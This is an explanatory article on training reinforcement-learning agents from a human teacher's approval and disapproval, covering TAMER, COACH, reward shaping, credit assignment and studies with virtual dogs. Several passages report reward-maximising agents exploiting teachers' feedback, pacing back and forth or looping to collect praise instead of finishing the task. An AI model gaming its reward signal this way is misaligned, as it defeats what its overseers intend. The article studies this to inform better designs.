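# Training agents with real-time approval and disapproval, and withdrawing the guidance as they improve

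## Agents, task rewards and a teacher's signals

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, meaning a program or robot that acts step by step, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Usually a designer decides in advance what earns reward and then leaves the agent to practise. A person, called the teacher, can also watch the agent and signal approval or disapproval of what it has just done. These signals are signed feedback, meaning they are positive or negative, and sometimes they also vary in size. Whitehead (1991) analysed an agent that learned from both the task's reward and a teacher's signals, which biased the agent's choices only for a time. Much later work follows the same plan. The teacher helps most at the start, before the agent has learned anything, and the agent should end by pursuing the task's own reward.

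### One small task

In a simple example, an agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a five-by-five grid and has to reach the top-right corner, moving one square at a time up, down, left or right. One run from start to goal is an episode. A teacher sits beside the screen and presses a plus key when a move looks good or a minus key when it looks bad.

The state is the information the agent uses to choose an action. Here it is the square the agent occupies, so there are 25 states. An action is one of the four moves. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the rule may involve chance. "Go up to the top row, then go right" is one policy, and picking a move at random is another. The task reward is 1 for the move that enters the goal and 0 for every other move. It is part of the task and does not depend on the teacher.

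The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of waiting:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Let γ be 0.9. The up-then-right policy reaches the goal in eight moves from the start, and only the eighth earns a point, so its return is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. An agent that wanders for fifty moves before it reaches the goal earns the same point, but its return is 0.9⁴⁹, which is less than 0.006.

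The agent is now one column to the left of the goal and two rows below it, three moves away. The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. For a step up, followed by the up-then-right policy, that is 0.9² = 0.81. A step left puts the agent four moves from the goal, so its action value is 0.9⁴, about 0.66. If the agent chooses between the two with equal probability in this square only, its expected return there is about 0.73, which is called the state value V. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) defines the advantage of an action as A = Q − V, which is about +0.08 for the step up and −0.08 for the step left.

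The advantage depends on the agent's habits. If the agent stops using the coin and always steps up in this square, the average there rises to 0.81 and the advantage of stepping up falls to zero. The move still leads to the goal just as fast, and its action value has not changed. A teacher who presses plus for good moves will therefore keep pressing it for the practised agent, while a teacher who presses plus for improvement will stop.

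### Why a rare reward makes learning slow

The agent starts with no basis for preferring one move in the grid over another, because none has earned a reward. If it picks at random among the available moves, it needs about 85 moves on average to reach the goal for the first time. In one-step Q-learning, a standard algorithm that revises one action value after each move, this first success changes only the estimate for the action that reached the goal, in the square where the agent took it. The estimates for the episode's earlier moves, good and bad, stay the same, and the agent needs further episodes to carry the information back towards the start.

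This is only a nuisance on 25 squares, but Whitehead showed that it can get much worse, using idealised state spaces in which the agent can undo every move and receives reward only at the goal. If a random move in such a space is more likely to lead away from the goal than towards it, the expected search time grows exponentially with the depth of the space, which is the largest possible distance to the goal. Even when only 55% of the moves that change the distance increase it, the search time rises steeply almost as soon as the depth begins to grow. Whitehead's example was a robot trying to build an engine by fitting parts together at random, where most possible actions are useless or counterproductive.

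Whitehead then added a critic, who responds to some of the agent's moves with a positive signal if the move was the best available and a negative one otherwise. The agent keeps a decaying average of these signals for each state and action, and adds it to the action value when choosing a move. With the critic's help, search time grows at most in proportion to the number of states. This bound is inversely proportional to how often the critic responds, so responding to one move in ten instead of every move raises it tenfold. The proof assumes that the critic never makes a mistake, which no human teacher can guarantee.

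Slow learning matters most when an agent can practise only a limited number of times. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, remarked that a robotic car cannot take a thousand attempts to learn to drive on mountain roads. A faster processor would not make those drives any shorter. The problem has persisted through several generations of algorithms. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, still counts sparse and delayed rewards among the central obstacles to efficient learning.

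### Poor but correct, rich but flawed

The standard comparison of the two signals comes from Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*. Their example of a task reward is chess, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything before the end. Such a reward is sparse, because it rarely gives an informative value, and delayed, because a blunder on move ten earns the same 0 as a brilliant move. Yet it is flawless by definition, because the reward and the rules of the game together determine which policies are best. A designer can still write a reward that misses what people want, and the agent will then optimise the wrong thing.

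The teacher on the grid can see the goal and can press minus after the agent's first step in the wrong direction, long before the task reward distinguishes good moves from bad ones. The press reflects the teacher's view of where the move leads in the long run, and it is delayed only by the teacher's reaction time. Teachers may respond to few moves, but each response marks a move as approved or disapproved. However, teachers also make mistakes, get bored and often settle for mediocre play.

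Early results from the game Tetris fit this picture. Knox and colleagues reported that an agent using a method called TAMER, which learned only from a model of its teacher's signals, cleared about 66 lines per game by its third game. Of four learning systems from other groups, three were still playing at random after a hundred games. After thousands of games, those three reached peaks of 3,183, 348,895 and 586,103 lines, far more than the TAMER agent cleared. The systems differed in their algorithms as well as their signals, so the gap does not measure human fallibility. It does show why someone would want both TAMER's early progress and the other systems' final performance.

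### Two meanings of "shaping"

Many papers call this kind of teaching "shaping". Reinforcement learning researchers borrowed the term from animal training and changed its meaning. Peterson (2001), in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, traces the practice to 1943, when the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two graduate students taught a pigeon to bowl in a Minneapolis flour mill. The word first appeared in print in 1951, in Skinner's *How to Teach Animals*, a short article with instructions for home experimenters. The trainer first pairs the click of a toy "cricket" with food until the click works as a reward by itself. To teach a dog to raise its head, the trainer then picks a line on the far wall, clicks whenever the head rises above it, and after a while picks a higher line.

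Two details of that method also matter whenever the learner is a machine. The first is timing, since Skinner warned that a delay of even one second destroys much of the effect. The second is that the standard for a reward rises during training, so a head height that earned a click in the first minute no longer earns one by the fifth.

Roboticists borrowed the method. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes a mobile robot that learned several tasks by successive approximation, and Kaplan, Oudeyer and Kubinyi (2002), in *Robotic clicker training*, applied the clicker to AIBO, Sony's robot dog. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, in *Cobot*, studied a software agent of that name in the text-based online community LambdaMOO. They gave the community's members commands to reward or punish it, and in five months of 2000 they collected 3,171 rewards and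 punishments from 254 people. Cobot learned the preferences of those who had clear ones, but its average reward fell, partly because satisfied users tended to stop responding.

In reinforcement learning, the meaning of "shaping" has since narrowed. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, kept Skinner's sense but noted that their colleagues mostly used the word for methods that combine an extra signal with the task reward into one number. This is reward shaping, and the extra signal need not come from a person. A programmer might, for example, add a small bonus for every step that brings the agent closer to the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified the bonuses that are certain to leave the best policy unchanged. These are the bonuses used in potential-based shaping, where each state has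 a score and the bonus is the discounted change in that score.

### Other things a teacher can offer

In a demonstration, the teacher steers the agent across the grid, and the agent imitates. In a correction, the teacher supplies a better version of something the agent did. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) distinguishes the two because a correction refers to a particular stretch of behaviour, while a demonstration stands alone. Advice is a conditional rule, such as "on the top row, go right". In a comparison, the teacher watches two runs and picks the better one. Comparisons now so dominate the training of language models that, according to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), people often use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean learning from pairwise preferences.

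These inputs give the agent different amounts of information. If the agent can move in four directions and gets a minus after stepping left, that counts against one move, but the agent still has to find out which of the other three is better. A demonstration shows it which move to make. Comparing two long runs reveals little about any single move, since the worse run may contain good ones, but it requires few judgements. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2017 system that needed human judgements amounting to as little as 1% of the agent's actions, though each judgement meant watching two clips.

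Signed feedback makes sense when the teacher can recognise a good action but can neither perform the task nor program the knowledge behind the judgement. Knox and Stone had in mind robots with more moving parts than a person can steer, and simulated helicopters that only an expert can fly. Advice may also fail in such cases, because people often see that something went badly without being able to say why. Zhang and colleagues compare the teacher to a sports coach who could never match the athlete, and they report that by 2018 some agents trained this way had outperformed their trainers. A teacher may be unable to program this knowledge in two different situations. In some tasks nobody can write a task reward at all, so the teacher is the only source of instruction. In others, such as the grid, anyone can write the task reward in one line, and the teacher adds a judgement of the moves along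 the way.

Other methods are also better in some cases. In Knox and Stone's experience, a teacher can judge each action when actions are several seconds apart, but can't keep up with several per second. For a teacher who lacks expertise in the task, *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) suggests comparisons. And where the agent can easily get plenty of practice and the task reward is right, human guidance may not improve the final result. For example, an agent that learned the board game Go entirely by itself surpassed an earlier one that had begun by imitating expert players.

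### Withdrawing the teacher and withdrawing the guidance

Teachers get tired and stop giving feedback. Their judgement also has faults that can hold back an agent that has surpassed it. Designers solve each problem with a separate withdrawal of the teacher's guidance.

Withdrawing the teacher means that the person stops giving feedback. The agent may still receive signals from a feedback predictor, a function trained on the teacher's past responses. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) builds on a system with such a predictor, which keeps supplying training signals after human feedback ends. Withdrawing the guidance means that the signals lose their influence on the agent, whatever their source. Knox and Stone did this in 2010 by multiplying a guidance weight by 0.98 after every episode (annealing), which left about half of it after 34 episodes and 13% after 100.

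Either withdrawal can happen without the other. If the grid's teacher leaves after episode 20 but a predictor keeps issuing pluses and minuses at full weight, the agent is as much under the teacher's influence as before, and the teacher's mistakes still affect it. If the teacher instead stays for 200 episodes while the weight shrinks at Knox and Stone's rate, each press by the end counts for less than 2% of what it did at first, so the teacher has almost no effect.

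The designer first has to decide whether the agent on the grid should treat a press of the plus key as a reward, an action value or an advantage, because it would learn something different in each case. The designer then has to turn the presses into behaviour, either through a predictor or by changing the policy directly. If there is also a task reward, the designer must combine it with the guidance and know how keeping the guidance permanently would affect the best policy. The designer then makes the two withdrawals and tests whether the agent performs well when judged by the task reward alone, preferably with real people as teachers.

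## What approval and disapproval measure

The agent on the five-by-five grid is three moves from the goal. It moves up, and the teacher presses the plus key, which the software records as +1. The designer can treat that number as a reward for the agent to maximise, a prediction of the move's later results, a comparison of the move with the agent's usual behaviour, or evidence that the move was right.

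### Four readings of one plus

An agent that treats the +1 as reward adds it to its return, like a point in a game. It then favours stepping up, as well as any move that leads back to a square where stepping up earns a plus. Suppose the teacher presses plus for every step towards the goal and does nothing otherwise. The agent can step down, step up again and collect another plus. Repeating this indefinitely earns more than the three pluses on the direct route, so the agent learns to pace back and forth near the goal.

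If the +1 is an action value, it already takes the future into account, because the teacher has considered where the step leads. The agent only has to predict the teacher's feedback for each of the four moves and take the move with the highest prediction, as TAMER does, without adding up future rewards. The prediction for stepping down is zero, so the agent has no reason to go back. The size of the signal matters a great deal under this interpretation. If the teacher later gives the same step a weaker plus because the agent seems to have learned it, the agent lowers its estimate of the step's value.

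If the agent treats the +1 as an advantage, it takes stepping up to be better than what it usually does in this square, and makes that step more likely. A weaker plus still makes the step more likely, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged, so the teacher can stop pressing without undoing what the agent has learned. The teacher can also press minus for a step that once earned a plus, if the agent has since found something better.

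When the +1 is treated as a noisy label, it means only that the step was right, and the teacher may have pressed it by mistake. If the teacher picks the correct key 80% of the time and the agent starts undecided, one plus raises the probability that the step is right to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. One plus and one minus leave it at 50%. The Advise algorithm interprets feedback this way. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, call such readings qualitative, and call readings quantitative if they measure how good or bad the behaviour was. Silence can also be informative, because a teacher who punishes mistakes and otherwise does nothing is approving by staying silent. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed algorithms that take the teacher's strategy into account when interpreting feedback.

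In many simple tasks, a learner that wants the treat behaves the same way as one that takes the treat to mean "correct". If the task is to press one lever once, both will press it. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a task with several steps and a way back to the start.

### People also reward what comes next

Early systems mostly let the teacher control the reward signal and left the learning algorithm unchanged. Thomaz and Breazeal tested the assumption behind this approach with Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which ordinary people used reward and punishment to train a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen. The players watched the robot as it learned by standard reinforcement learning.

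Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people rewarded the robot both for what it had just done and for what they wanted it to do next. A standard algorithm cannot interpret the second kind of reward correctly. If the agent on the grid has just stepped left and the teacher presses plus to encourage it to go up, the algorithm credits the step left. In *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal reported that people also changed how they taught as they worked out how the robot learned. This is another problem with treating feedback as reward, because a task's reward is supposed to stay the same throughout training.

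The researchers then gave teachers a separate way to guide the robot's next action. In a second user study, the robot's learning improved significantly on several measures. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra information in the guidance, so the result does not show how much the mixed signals had harmed learning. It does show that teachers had been using one key for two purposes, and that a designer can provide a separate key for each.

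### Teaching a dog to take the long way home

Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested the interpretation of feedback as reward more directly. They asked people recruited online to teach a virtual dog to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. The yard had nine tiles, and the correct route took four steps. After each step, the teacher moved a slider that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. The researchers scored each slider position from −1 to +1.

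In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 separate moves, each by a different dog. Adding up their scores shows what a dog would earn by walking in a loop. One loop follows the path most of the way, cuts back through the garden and ends where it began. Its scores added up to +1.20 on average, which makes it a positive reward cycle. A dog that wanted treats could keep earning them by repeating the loop and never entering the house.

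The calculation assumes that two scoldings cancel two praises, which a teacher might dispute. The researchers asked participants what a dog would prefer, and 35 of the 39 thought it would choose two scoldings and four praises over nothing. By their own answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop worth repeating. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on the same experiment, found only one person whose feedback suited a reward-maximising dog. People created cycles about as often when the slider offered physical rewards and punishments (36 of 40) as when it offered only praise and scolding (35 of 40).

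Not all the scores fit a right-or-wrong label either. One group of 15 people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 people rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. This second group may have been teaching "stay on the path" first and leaving the house for later, or they may have expected the dog to understand that all path tiles are alike.

Because judging isolated moves is an odd way to teach, the next experiments followed a single dog over several days. The dog's behavior was scripted to improve regardless of feedback, and on the last day it walked the profitable loop. After two perfect days, the loop still earned an average of +0.67, and 24 of 37 teachers gave it a positive total. In a longer version with 41 teachers and seven perfect days, the average fell to +0.19, which was not distinguishable from zero. Teachers still rewarded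 the correct steps along the path, but less than before. This decline is hard to reconcile with feedback as a fixed reward or a fixed label, but is expected if feedback measures advantage.

Ho and colleagues then tested whether teachers would correct a dog that visibly exploited them. They ran three experiments with 180 people each, in which the dog (or, in one version, a child) actually learned from the feedback. Four of the six learning algorithms maximised reward, and the other two treated feedback as evidence about what the teacher wanted. Teachers kept all six on the path, but could reliably teach only the two evidence-based learners to finish the task. The reward-maximising learners tended to stay outside and collect praise. A simulated teacher that rewarded arrival and punished detours could train all six, so the task was not too hard. The human teachers did not reduce their praise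 for intermediate steps any more when the learner exploited it than when it did not.

Among the reward maximisers, agents that could plan ahead were generally harder to teach than agents that learned by trial and error, because a better optimiser finds the loop sooner. Treating approval and disapproval as reward is therefore a poor choice for a designer who expects to upgrade the algorithm later.

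People seem to think about punishment in general in the same way. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the message.

Treating feedback as reward can still work. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2011 system, later used as an example of training a prosthetic arm's controller, that treated each press as a reward of +0.5 or −0.5. It learned useful behaviour when the feedback was consistent and got worse when it was not. The dog experiments are also small, and their virtual dog is motivated only by the teacher's rewards, whereas a real dog might tire of the task.

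### How far ahead should the agent look?

A designer can still treat feedback as reward but make the agent short-sighted. With a discount factor (γ) of zero, the agent maximises only the next feedback signal and gains nothing from a loop. Treating feedback as reward then leads to the same choices as treating it as action value, because the return contains only one signal. As γ rises, the two interpretations lead to different choices. With γ at 0.99, the feedback of 38 of the 39 teachers in the first dog experiment would have led a reward maximiser into a cycle.

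Knox and Stone studied this question by having people train agents that used different discount factors. In tasks that ended at a goal, agents that looked far ahead did badly because their trainers gave more approval than disapproval, and reaching the goal ended the approval. Looking ahead worked better when the task continued after the agent reached the goal. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that this approach needs a model of the environment and special treatment of the way episodes end.

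A short-sighted agent avoids the loops but depends entirely on the teacher's foresight. If the teacher presses plus only at the goal, the agent learns nothing about the moves that lead there. The right discount factor therefore depends on whether the teacher or the agent is looking ahead.

### The same step after good and bad behaviour

Even a teacher with perfect foresight may give the same action different feedback at different times. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with another virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

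Each participant trained one dog for three episodes, giving feedback after every step on a slider from −50 to 50. In the first two episodes, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the alright route. The researchers then compared participants' feedback across the three conditions for the first step of that episode, which was the same for every dog.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
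|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

On average, people who had watched a bad dog mildly approved of the step, and everyone else disapproved. The bad condition differed significantly from each of the others, which did not differ significantly from one another. Earlier studies had found that teachers give less feedback as training goes on, but tiredness could explain that. Tiredness does not turn approval into disapproval, so this experiment is better evidence that people compare a step with the agent's recent behaviour.

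The result is weaker evidence that the teachers are reporting an advantage. An alright dog that takes the alright route is doing what it always does, so the advantage of its first step is zero. But the teachers' average response was −18.3, lower even than for the good dog, whose behaviour had got worse. Perhaps these teachers also had a fixed standard and were annoyed that two episodes of training had achieved nothing.

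The experiment also measured feedback on only one step of one small task, after two episodes. Each person saw only one condition, so the experiment could not show an individual teacher switching from positive to negative feedback as an agent improved. It also could not show whether the size of the feedback tracks the size of the advantage, or what happens over hundreds of episodes. Telling people in advance how good the dog was may have encouraged them to make the comparison. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part.

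A wrong assumption about fading approval can undo training. Researchers training a wheeled robot with TAMER gave it many quick rewards for staying still in front of a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. The single reward had lowered the value TAMER assigned to staying still, although they had meant it as encouragement.

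### Three algorithms, three kinds of feedback

A designer who can't tell which reading is right would like an algorithm that works under several. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, proposed E-COACH for this purpose. It is a variant of COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on the advantage reading. They analysed it under three kinds of feedback:

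- **Reward feedback** is the task's own reward for the latest step.
- **Policy feedback** is 1 if the step matches the teacher's intended policy and 0 if it does not.
- **Advantage feedback** is the step's advantage over the agent's current policy.

They proved that E-COACH converges under all three. With reward feedback, its average update points in the direction that increases the return, so the algorithm settles at a local optimum or a saddle point, which may not be the best policy. Advantage feedback gives the same average update, because the advantages of later steps average to zero, leaving only the current step's advantage.

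Their proof for policy feedback is simpler. An agent that always matches the teacher's policy receives 1 + γ + γ² and so on, and every mismatch removes a term from the sum, so matching the teacher collects the most feedback. But this argument assumes that the agent can keep receiving feedback forever. If the episode ends at the goal, so does the feedback, and the agent on the five-by-five grid can again do better by pacing back and forth. The proof does not contradict the dog experiments, because entering the house ended the day.

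Shah and colleagues also compared E-COACH with Q-learning and the original version of TAMER on a ten-by-ten grid, using a program to supply the feedback. They ran each algorithm ten times for 150 episodes, stopping any episode after 1,000 steps, and averaged the reward. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did well with policy feedback but poorly with reward feedback, as its design would suggest, because it chooses the move with the best immediate signal and relies on the teacher to account for later consequences.

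TAMER also had difficulty with advantage feedback, which is more surprising. The action with the highest advantage is always the action with the highest value, so choosing it should work if TAMER's predictions keep up as the advantages change. Shah and colleagues note that MacGlashan and colleagues had found TAMER doing well with advantage feedback in other experiments. The disagreement may come from the version of TAMER, the task or the speed at which the feedback changed, and this one grid doesn't settle it. Q-learning's success with advantage feedback has also only been observed, not proved.

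The simulated teachers in this comparison always gave exactly the kind of feedback they were supposed to give. Human teachers may mix all three kinds or give feedback that fits none of them, as did those who rewarded the dog for walking the wrong way along the path.

### Finding out what a particular teacher means

Designers can remove some of this uncertainty by asking teachers. The most useful question is what they mean by doing nothing, because an agent that guesses wrong will misread a large part of the session. Designers can also tell teachers in advance how the agent will interpret silence. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which doing so changed what teachers meant by silence, and the agent learned well only if its interpretation matched the instructions. They also report that some teachers mainly reward, some mainly punish and some hardly respond, and that experience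 of training pets can affect which they do.

The designer can observe other differences more easily than ask about them. Before training starts, the designer can show the teacher every move in a small part of the task, as in the first dog experiment, and add up the scores around each loop. If any loop has a positive total, a far-sighted agent should not treat this teacher's feedback as reward. A teacher who responds only when the agent finishes the task is a safer but slower source of reward.

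The designer can test for an advantage by showing the teacher the same mediocre step twice, once after a run of bad behaviour and once after a run of good behaviour. If the teacher approves after the bad run and disapproves after the good one, the feedback depends on the policy, and an algorithm that expects a fixed value for each action will be trained on values that shift as the policy changes. If the response stays the same, an action value or a label is more plausible. Which of those two fits better depends on whether the teacher uses the size of the signal. In the first dog experiment, 79% of responses fell almost exactly on one of the slider's five marked points, so the difference between 0.6 and 0.7 probably means little.

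The timing of the key presses shows whether the teacher is judging the last move or encouraging the next one. If many presses come just before the agent acts, the designer can add a second key for guidance. All these checks are worth repeating later in training, because a teacher who at first marks moves right or wrong may eventually respond only to surprises.

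## Training a predictor of the teacher's feedback

A teacher on the five-by-five grid judges only the moves the agent makes. To choose its next move, the agent needs a number for every available move, including those nobody has judged. A feedback predictor, Ĥ(s, a), provides these numbers by estimating the signal the teacher would give if the agent took action a in state s. Knox and Stone (2008) described the best-known learner of this kind, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). Bahrpeyma classes TAMER as reward replacement because the agent maximises predicted feedback instead of a task reward.

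### TAMER step by step

The agent repeats a short cycle at every time step:

1. It adds up the signals the teacher has given since the last step. Call the total h.
2. If h is not zero, it computes the prediction error, h − Ĥ(s, a), for the action the teacher has just judged.
3. It changes Ĥ so that the error shrinks.
4. It observes the new state, computes Ĥ for each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction.

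On the grid, Ĥ can be a table with one entry for each move in each square, and every entry starts at zero. Suppose each update removes a fifth of the error. The agent moves up and the teacher presses plus, so the error is 1 and the entry for that move rises to 0.2. At the next plus for the same move, the error is 0.8 and the entry rises to 0.36. After ten presses, the entry is about 0.89.

It never has to reach 1. If H is the function that describes how the teacher really responds, the agent only needs the moves in the right order:

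Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) exactly when H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂)

Once Ĥ ranks the actions in the same order as H in every state, an agent that chooses by Ĥ behaves like one that could read H directly. A few presses from the teacher can be enough for Ĥ to rank four moves correctly, long before its predicted values are accurate.

### Why one step ahead can be enough

Step 4 compares immediate signals only, as if the discount factor γ were zero. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) justifies this on the grounds that trainers already consider where a move leads when they give feedback, and that they give it soon after the move. Learning Ĥ then becomes supervised learning, which means fitting a function to labelled examples.

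In exchange for this simplicity, the teacher has to judge the route as well as the goal, including which way to turn at a particular corner. Knox and colleagues had built a far-sighted learner that succeeded on a grid with 30 states, but it needed further changes before it could handle more complex tasks.

### Why silence changes nothing

The agent skips the update when the teacher gives no feedback (h = 0). A teacher who presses nothing may approve, be distracted, or have left because the agent already behaves well enough, so Knox and Stone treated the action as unlabelled.

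Recording silence as zero could have made the agent abandon good moves after the teacher left. Suppose the best move in some square has a prediction of 1 and a mediocre move has 0.3. Each visit without feedback would reduce the best move's prediction by a fifth. After six visits it would be down to 0.26, and the agent would switch to the mediocre move with no teacher there to correct it.

This matters because teachers are often silent. In the 2008 Tetris experiment, feedback per game rose until the third game and then fell sharply, although the games stayed about the same length. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note the same decline in several TAMER studies, and they looked for a signal that would continue when people stopped pressing keys. They filmed visitors to an Amsterdam science museum training a TAMER agent to play the platform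 game Infinite Mario, with 561 people taking part. They then trained a network to predict the visitors' key presses from their faces. In a simulation, an agent could learn from those predictions alone.

Skipping silent steps throws away information when a teacher uses silence to approve or disapprove. Loftin and his colleagues' algorithms, which use silence, learned faster than algorithms that treat feedback as a number.

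### Why a greedy agent still explores

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate is called greedy. Reinforcement learners usually add some random actions, because a greedy one can repeat the first thing that worked and never find anything better. Nearly all the early TAMER agents took no random actions. The teacher directs their exploration by disapproving of moves. If the grid agent steps left and gets a minus, the entry for that step falls below zero. The other three moves are still at zero, so the agent tries one of those next time.

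This depends on the teacher withholding praise from mediocre moves. After one plus for an acceptable move, the agent ranks it above every untried move in that square and repeats it until the teacher objects. Knox and Stone recognised that choosing greedily is not enough when the teacher doesn't know about some action or can't judge its value.

### Sharing out a late signal

So far each key press has referred to the agent's latest move. That is reasonable when moves are seconds apart, but not in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. In Knox and Stone's version the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and they assumed that nobody can respond in less than 200, so the agent has already acted again by the time the teacher presses a key.

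Their solution was to divide each signal among recent steps. They assumed that the teacher has one step in mind, and they gave each step a credit equal to the probability that it was the one. Let f be the probability density of the teacher's delay. If step i began tᵢ seconds before the signal and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, with t₀ = 0, its credit is

cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ

For Mountain Car they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. The density is then 1/0.4, or 2.5 per second, inside that window and zero outside it. If a step has just ended when the teacher presses the key, the credits are:

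| Step | Seconds before the press | Time inside the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Fourth | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The credits add up to 1. The agent compares the signal with the credit-weighted average of its predictions for these steps. Suppose Ĥ has only two weights, one for pushing left and one for pushing right, both at zero. The car pushed left four steps ago and right on the three steps since, and the teacher presses plus. Pushing right gets a total credit of 0.625 and pushing left gets 0.375. The error is 1, so with a step size of 0.2 the weight for right rises to 0.125 and the weight for left to 0.075.

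If the teacher meant to praise the push to the right, the push to the left gained credit only because it happened at about the same time. Later presses can correct this. Suppose the next plus arrives after a longer run of pushes to the right, which receive all the credit. The prediction is 0.125, the error is 0.875, and the weight for right rises to 0.3 while the weight for left does not change.

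The formula allows for the teacher's reaction time but not for other mismatches between what the teacher sees and what the software records. Knox and colleagues found two of these when they trained Nexi, a wheeled robot that responded to the position of an object the trainer could move. Nexi took a moment to start moving after each change of action, so they made every action last at least 1.5 seconds. When the object left the cameras' range, the software kept using its last known position, so the trainer was judging a situation the robot had not registered. This was the most common cause of failed sessions until they added an alarm. Nexi eventually learned five behaviours, each of which took between 4.7 and 27.3 minutes of active training. Knox did all the training himself, so these times are weak evidence of how long a novice would need.

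### Tetris and Mountain Car

The first trainers who were not researchers on the project worked with Tetris. Five of the nine knew artificial intelligence well, and four had no background in computer science. Each practised for two runs, and Knox and Stone reported the third. The agent chose where each falling piece should land and made less than one decision a second, so people could judge every placement and the delay formula was unnecessary. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

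The systems that eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines searched directly for a good policy. Knox and Stone suspected that their TAMER agent did worse because of its algorithm rather than its trainers. It learned by small updates of a fixed step size, an approach that had repeatedly failed at Tetris even without human trainers. When they trained Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the task reward, it cleared only about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games. They also thought that a weighted sum of board features might be expressive enough to choose good placements but not to predict a teacher's signals. The experiment can't separate these explanations from the possibility that the trainers' own judgement limited the agent.

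The comparison was closer in Mountain Car, because Knox and Stone could give Sarsa the same form of model that TAMER used. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 episodes, the first for practice. The task reward was −1 per time step, so a faster climb scored higher. The researchers told the trainers to aim for the highest score but never gave that score to the agent. They tuned one Sarsa agent to do well over the first three episodes and another over 20.

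On average, the TAMER agents consistently beat the Sarsa agent tuned for three episodes. They also beat the Sarsa agent tuned for 20 episodes during the first five episodes, and then performed about as well. Agents trained by the best five people consistently beat both Sarsa agents, while those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than the one tuned for 20 episodes. Some of this gap between trainers must be luck, since Knox and Stone ranked the trainers by their results in the same experiment. Programming knowledge doesn't explain the gap, because the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

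The comparison also favored Sarsa, because the researchers tuned its settings over fifty or more rounds of trials that are not included in the results. TAMER agents still kept up with Sarsa from the first few episodes, which is good evidence that the method learns quickly, at least on a small problem with two state variables.

### Deep TAMER

The Tetris agent received the board as 22 numbers that researchers had chosen by hand, including the height of each column and the number of covered holes. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) wanted people to train agents that saw only the screen of the Atari game Bowling, without such a summary. At every step, the predictor received two successive images, each 160 pixels square, for a total of 51,200 numbers.

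They replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network, which had too many parameters to train from feedback alone, since a teacher gives perhaps a thousand signals in 15 minutes. So they trained the part that processes images, called the encoder, before any teacher gave feedback. Using images from random play, it learned to compress the screen into 100 numbers from which a second network could reconstruct it. They then froze the encoder's 76,035 parameters, so the teacher's feedback only had to train a small network on top, with two layers of 16 units and one output for each action.

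They also changed the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Deep TAMER applies the error to each recent step separately and weights it by that step's credit:

loss = c × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

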